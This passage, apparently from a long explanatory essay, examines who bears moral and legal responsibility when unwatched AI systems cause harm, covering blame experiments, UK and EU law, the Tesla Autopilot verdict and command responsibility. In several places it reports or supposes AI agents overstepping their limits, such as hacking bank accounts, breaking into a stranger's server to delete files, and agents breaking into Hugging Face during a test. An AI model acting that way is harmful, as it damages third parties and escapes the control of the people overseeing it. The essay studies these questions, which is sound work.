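| Proposal | Who answers if Ruth is dead |
|---|---|
| Strict answerability | The provider and the maker of the design program, if they contributed and had a duty to guard against leaks |
| Responsibility accepted in advance | Whoever signed, if she is still alive and in office |
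| Gong's rule | The provider, if it helped to make the situation uncontrolled and expected to profit |
| List's comparison with groups | The agent, if it is a moral agent; otherwise whoever has agreed to take on its liability |
| Limited personhood | The agent, up to the value of its capital or insurance |

When an autonomous agent has no owner, legal personhood adds a source of money for compensation without letting a living owner escape liability. A law could limit personhood to ownerless agents, but people might then have a reason to hide their ownership.

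### The nearest human

The public may blame someone for a failure before philosophers agree on who should answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

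The nearest human is easy to blame because she is visible, has a name, and often had formal authority to intervene. The other causes may lie in design decisions that hundreds of people made years earlier. Someone can also be in a moral crumple zone if she deserves some blame but receives too much, as may have happened to the operator of the Uber car in Tempe. Ruth deserves no blame, but Omar's readers know her name and have never heard of the file converter.

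### Whom people blame in experiments

Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the study, co-author Iyad Rahwan suggests that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve car manufacturers. He concludes that regulators may need to set safety rules to correct this.

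Other experiments differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes one in which a human, a company or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the human or the company for the same decision. In another study of driving, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

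How much the machine decides for itself may explain some of the difference. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. People rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

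Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money by hacking and the person did it. Participants rated the human's blame at about 87 and the AI's at 57. They blamed the human more whether she gave the order or carried it out.

In another experiment, the AI again chose to hack, but its developer had failed to test it for security and the user had left it unsupervised. People blamed the user less than when the story did not mention a developer, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. Splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its instructions also reduced the user's blame, from 50 to 28. People tend to divide blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, although the rating scale does not require this and Kiener may be right that responsibility does not work that way.

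In these stories it was clear who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes whose cause was unclear. In four experiments, participants read about a team at a bank, either two humans or a human and an AI, that made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants rated how responsible one human member was from 0 to 100, and some had to imagine being that person.

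| Participants | Whose responsibility they rated | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602, serious mistake | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 602, minor mistake | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 601 | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Rows with the same number of participants come from the same experiment. In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when her teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to shift blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people thought the AI had less autonomy and that this helped to explain the result, whereas beliefs about whether it had a mind did not. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

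These results fit Carro and Lagnado's. People seem to blame whoever they think was free to decide. They blame the AI if a story makes clear that it chose to do something harmful, but if they cannot tell who went wrong, they assume that the human was free to decide.

If an AI cannot pay, the blame assigned to it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives it by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each person read two of four cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

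One case resembles Omar's, except that the user was careless. An author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploaded it to an AI system without asking. The company behind the system trained it on the file, and it later reproduced long passages for strangers. One participant's answers show how the blame shifted.

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
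| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| The participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Removing the AI made this participant harsher on the author and the editor, and more lenient towards the company. Across all four cases, people had blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. This figure assumes the company should take over the AI's whole share. When measured against a proportional increase in everyone's share, blame still shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

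Nguyen and colleagues relate this to Elish's moral crumple zone, although here the person who takes the blame may be the victim. Their participants all had university degrees and judged the cases alone from short descriptions, so a jury that heard evidence and discussed it might decide differently.

### Which proposals would make the problem worse?

Making an AI a legal person would keep its share of the fault from moving to the victim, but this would help the victim only if the AI had enough money or somebody else guaranteed its debts. Suppose the author in the experiment lost $100,000 and each party paid only its own share. He would recover $75,000 under the participant's second answer, and the same amount if the AI were a legal person with no money, because nobody would pay its 15%. If the company had to take over the AI's share, he would recover $90,000.

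A company could use responsibility accepted in advance to create a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she can't control. It might give a junior employee the title of "AI accountability lead", a higher salary and no power to stop the system. Champagne and Tonkens require the person to have high standing, which makes this abuse less likely but doesn't guarantee her authority over the system. A better test is whether she has ever refused to let a system run, and whether the company accepted her decision.

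Gong's rule could make matters better or worse, depending on whom people apply it to. Ruth saved a few hours a week, while the provider may have earned millions from selling the agent. If people apply the rule only to whoever switched the agent on, it will add to the blame that falls on the nearest human. If they apply it to everyone who helped to give up control and expected to gain, the provider will have to answer too.

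Strict answerability looks the least harmful, because it asks for an account without deciding who is to blame. But if Ruth is the first to explain herself, the public may take her explanation for a confession. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held the human more responsible when the cause was unclear. Omar should therefore be able to question Ruth and the provider at the same time. The provider also knows more about the file converter than Ruth does, and can stop it from hiding another novel in a picture.

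## How the law assigns responsibility

Omar, the novelist whose book Ruth's agent leaked, could also sue for the $100,000 he lost. A court can order someone to pay even if she does not deserve blame. For example, if a courier carelessly backs a van into a shop window, his employer has to pay for the glass. Legislators can decide who is liable for a loss, even if nobody was in control when the harm happened. Whether a victim recovers the money depends largely on what he has to prove.

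### Five methods

The table compares five methods in the broad form they take in English and American law.

| Method | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty with an unwatched system |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, which caused harm of a foreseeable kind. | Everyone may have taken reasonable care. |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm. | A harmful act does not always reveal a defect. |
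| Strict liability | The defendant's property or activity caused harm of a kind the rule covers. | Legislators or judges must first decide which systems the rule covers. |
| Liability for another's acts | Somebody else committed a legal wrong while acting for the defendant, usually as an employee. | A machine is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong. |
| Duties fixed to a role | The defendant held the role and did not do what it required. | Somebody has to hold the role. |

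Negligence is the usual starting point. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), people in California are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that negligence may come to dominate claims about AI agents because courts can adapt it to the facts. Omar would probably recover nothing from Ruth for negligence, because she tested her agent and read its logs. He would have a better claim if she had promised in a contract to keep his manuscript secret.

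Strict liability would help an injured person because the defendant would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The law has traditionally applied it to owners of wild animals and users of explosives.

Companies use AI agents to do employees' work, so liability for another's acts seems to fit them. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that AI agents are less predictable than staff. They add that the law does not make people absolutely responsible for human agents or for tools. A person's responsibility depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took, so the same questions arise as in negligence.

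### The user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches duties to a role. A person is a "user-in-charge" if she is in an authorised vehicle with a suitable automated feature engaged, and is in position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The woman watching a film on the motorway would be a user-in-charge if her car were authorised.

A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, so she is immune from prosecution if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or her own condition and qualifications, so she could still face a charge for being drunk or unlicensed. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the self-driving feature works where it should not.

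*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or developer, which takes on responsibility for how it drives. If no one in the vehicle needs to be able to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The user's immunity ends once the car has issued a transition demand and the period for responding has run out. If the period is ten seconds and she needs twelve, the law treats her for the last two seconds like a driver who sat at the wheel and did nothing. But she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

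The Act's immunity also covers harm that the car starts to cause before she takes over. If it swerves towards a cyclist and she seizes the wheel half a second before the impact, she is still immune, unless her own driving in that half second was worse than a careful and competent driver's and contributed to the crash.

In court, the defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to respond to the car's demand had not run out. If she argues that the car failed to cope when she did not respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The car's record of when it issued the demand could therefore determine whether she has committed a crime.

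Another provision comes close to outlawing any period when nobody controls a vehicle. Using a vehicle on a road with nobody in position to control it is an offence, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. However, the test seems to concern where a person is, not whether she is ready to act, so someone absorbed in a film in the driver's seat would satisfy it.

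An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. *Liability to Licensing* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) lists it as already in force. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to wait for the driver, the carmaker and its suppliers to settle who that was.

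The 2024 Act is only partly in force. Its rules on permits for automated taxis and buses mostly took effect in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government asked for evidence on subjects including transition demands, according to *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). By late July it had not published its response. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, in the second half of 2027. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the authorities can authorise a vehicle.

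### The Benavides verdict

An American jury took a different approach in a case involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

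The jury could hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. In August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the driver, responsible for the rest. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

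Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame, saying that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* treats the case as an old product liability question about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. The article cites a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that advertises its car this way should expect some drivers to stop watching the road.

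Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July supporting the company. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and reports that business groups filed a separate brief. They object to a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

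The verdict fits the evidence that people cannot reliably watch a machine that rarely needs intervention. It also avoids the result of the Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged only the operator. But nobody knew the shares of responsibility until six years after the crash, and another jury might have divided them differently. Under the British Act, a driver can know much more clearly in advance who is responsible, but only in authorised vehicles.

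Britain is addressing the marketing problem separately. Simmons & Simmons explain that from January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to British users unless the authorities have recognised it as able to drive itself.

### "The AI did it"

Software agents have no equivalent of a user-in-charge. Since January 2026, however, California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

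This prohibition stops a company from treating its software as an independent wrongdoer, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that others were partly at fault. The claimant must still prove the rest of her case.

AB 316 prevents people from using a machine's autonomy alone as an excuse, so if Omar sued Ruth in California, she could not argue that the agent leaked the novel on its own. She could still argue that nobody had reason to expect two working programs to hide a book in a picture, and that argument would probably succeed. The law therefore leaves the excuse of unforeseeability, which Matthias's argument relies on.

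### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make it easier for an injured person to claim without proving carelessness. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

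A patient who cannot inspect a neural network might find even this difficult. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
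- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the whole amount from one of them, which can then seek the others' shares.

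The hospital cart whose five notes caused a seizure shows the limits of these rules. The directive covers the patient's broken hip, and he would not need to show that the firm was careless. But the firm escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the product stays within the manufacturer's control, for instance through updates, that knowledge includes what was learned after the sale. Once the first hospital reported the seizure, the firm could no longer use this defence for carts it kept updating.

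Omar would recover nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and it does not cover the loss of a publishing contract. The directive would also not apply to the retired programmer who gave an agent to a food bank if the agent was free, open-source software that he developed outside any business.

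The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which countries must pass by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Many countries were behind schedule in the summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company.

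### A duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that she may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An "AI accountability lead" with no power to stop the system would not meet this standard.

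These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The duty may not apply to many unattended agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act covers most agents as AI systems but does not necessarily class them as high-risk. They also think its approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely on their own. A provider could satisfy a designer's checklist by including a stop button, even if nobody is available to press it.

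The oversight duty could also affect compensation. A court might treat it as one of the mandatory safety rules whose breach leads to a presumption of defect. If so, its postponement delays a useful argument for people injured by a high-risk system.

### A stranger's photographs

To see how these laws differ, suppose Priya's agent runs out of storage while tidying billing records at two in the morning. It breaks into a home server belonging to Jonas, whom she has never met, and deletes his files to make room. He pays $3,000 to recover his family photographs and loses $20,000 because work he had prepared for a client is gone.

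If this happened in California, Jonas could sue both Priya's company and the agent's developer for negligence. Under AB 316, neither could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Jonas would still have to show that the company or the developer failed to take ordinary care, perhaps because the company gave a billing agent unrestricted internet access and left it running with no alarm. Since the incidents of July 2026, a developer would also find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable. Jonas could ask for the whole $23,000, though a court might reduce the amount if his password was easy to guess.

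If the agent were a new product and Jonas lived in an EU country that had adopted the directive, he could claim from the provider without proving that it had been careless. The court would probably presume a defect, because breaking into a stranger's server while tidying invoices looks like an obvious malfunction. But he could recover only the $3,000, because he used the client's files for his profession. To recover the rest, or to sue Priya's company, which only used the agent, he would have to rely on national negligence law.

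The SAFE AI Act, a draft American law, addresses cases like his more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer. Jonas is a third party, and nobody intended the agent to enter his server, so his first claim would be against the developer. The Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

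Jonas would therefore be best off in California if he could prove carelessness, and in Europe if he could not. Under all three approaches, he would also need to find out whose agent it was.

### The remaining gaps

Much of the argument in 2026 concerned the companies that develop the models. Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for these companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. Stan (2026) likewise finds no clear answer in the law in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

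Developers' responsibility is hard to determine because knowledge and control are spread along a chain. Reed and colleagues describe how a developer trains a model, one or more other firms adapt it, and a user puts it to use. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user, who knows the task, may never learn of those weaknesses, partly because companies keep them confidential. Some risks, like the one that exposed Omar's novel, arise only when the parts are combined.

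Reed and colleagues propose keeping the user primarily responsible in regulated industries but also extending the rules to developers and intermediaries, according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. Microsoft, which supplies such systems, helped to fund the research, though extending the rules to suppliers does not obviously serve its interests.

AB 316 and the AI Act both assume that a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this assumption fails when many agents work together. She wants legislators to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that trace who did what. In Jonas's case, such a record could matter more than any rule about fault.

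The law may also cover harm during testing poorly. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European liability rules after incidents that included pre-release tests. The European Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The product liability directive may not help, because a company escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Only individuals can claim under the directive, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face, whose platform OpenAI's agents broke into during a test in July 2026.

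Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies the main dispute as whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). Its example is an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and whose agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. Supporters of strict liability can argue that companies should therefore have to include that harm in their costs, while supporters of negligence can reply that a single mistake does not show that anyone was at fault.

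Strict liability also leaves open who should bear it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, would place it on whoever runs the model, including a private individual who runs an open model at home, and would extend it to criminal law. This makes the responsible person easy to identify, but she may be unable to find a flaw that the developer could have found, in which case the law itself would make her a moral crumple zone.

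### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest medieval English law as a model for these questions. It distinguished between ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, wild foxes and wolves. The researchers would classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them, as Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

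| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice. The city must correct it and compensate people. | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Society largely tolerates it. |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation. | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create further agents without human oversight. Existing law might reach nobody. |

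Strict rules for owners do not address systems that have no owner. Medieval people killed wolves, which had no owner to sue. The nearest equivalent for an ownerless agent is to switch off its server.

Some systems are hard to classify. Farrar gives OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but everyone soon knew whose agents they were, so they seem closer to escaped pit bulls. An agent can also suddenly change category even if its software stays the same. If Ruth died and nobody noticed her agent, it would change from a Pomeranian to a fox.

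### Commanders and weapons

Civilians whom an unlawful attack injures can rarely sue anyone, so the laws of war rely mostly on states and commanders. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whichever soldier was at fault. Individual commanders may also be criminally responsible under a doctrine called command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander responsible for crimes by her forces if:

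- the forces were under her effective control, and the crimes resulted from her failure to control them properly;
- she knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to commit them;
- she did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent the crimes, or to have them investigated and prosecuted.

Command responsibility can make a commander liable for a subordinate's crime even if the commander gave no order and was not present. That seems well suited to weapons that nobody is watching, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which the law does not attribute to a machine. If a weapon misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier and no human meant to hit civilians, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

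A commander can still be guilty because of her own decision, for example if she launched an autonomous weapon knowing that it would hit civilians. Command responsibility also applies as usual if a human subordinate aims the weapon at a village and she lets it happen. States could extend the doctrine by treating a weapon as a subordinate, so that a commander who ignored reports of its mistakes would be responsible for the next one. That would partly address Sparrow's worry that no one is responsible for what such weapons do, because the commander would have had a chance to withdraw the weapon.

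States have been discussing new rules on autonomous weapons since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a text. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. As 2026 ends, no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force, and the general laws of war still apply to them.

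The United States and China also discussed the subject when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

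The two governments have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, both published accounts of a meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The unwritten promise of 2026 is broader, but a commander could not be tried for breaking it, and the governments could later disagree about what "involved" meant.

### Does liability restore control?

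A sceptic might say that all these laws miss the point:

1. An unwatched system is dangerous because nobody can steer it in time.
2. Liability decides who pays after the harm has happened.
3. So liability does nothing about the danger.

The second premise leaves out how people act when they expect to pay for accidents. Suppose a company could monitor its agents live for $50,000 a year, which would reduce the yearly chance of a $2 million accident from 5% to 1%. Monitoring would cut the expected harm by $80,000 a year, so a company that had to pay for the whole accident would save money by doing it. The people monitoring the agents would not have operational control at every moment, but they would notice problems sooner and could step in.

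By the same calculation, liability fails when a company expects to pay too little of the damage. A company that expects to pay only a third, as Tesla did before punitive damages, would save about $27,000 by monitoring, too little to justify buying it. Punitive damages can make up the difference, which is one argument for the $200 million. A company with only $500,000 to lose would save just $20,000, so it would need compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect its precautions. Liability also fails if victims like Jonas cannot find out whose agent harmed them, because then nobody expects to pay.

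Liability also reduces risk only when it falls on someone who can do something about that risk. The threat of a larger fine will not make a tired driver able to watch a motorway for three hours, but it might lead the manufacturer to fit a camera that detects when she looks away. The British immunity follows this reasoning. It removes liability from the user while she is not driving and places duties on the company that can change the software.

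When no payment can repair a harm, the law has to act before the harm happens. British prosecutors will be able to charge someone for sending out a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, even if it hurts nobody. Priya has no comparable duty. Her billing agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the prospect of a lawsuit is her only legal reason not to leave it running overnight with nobody watching.
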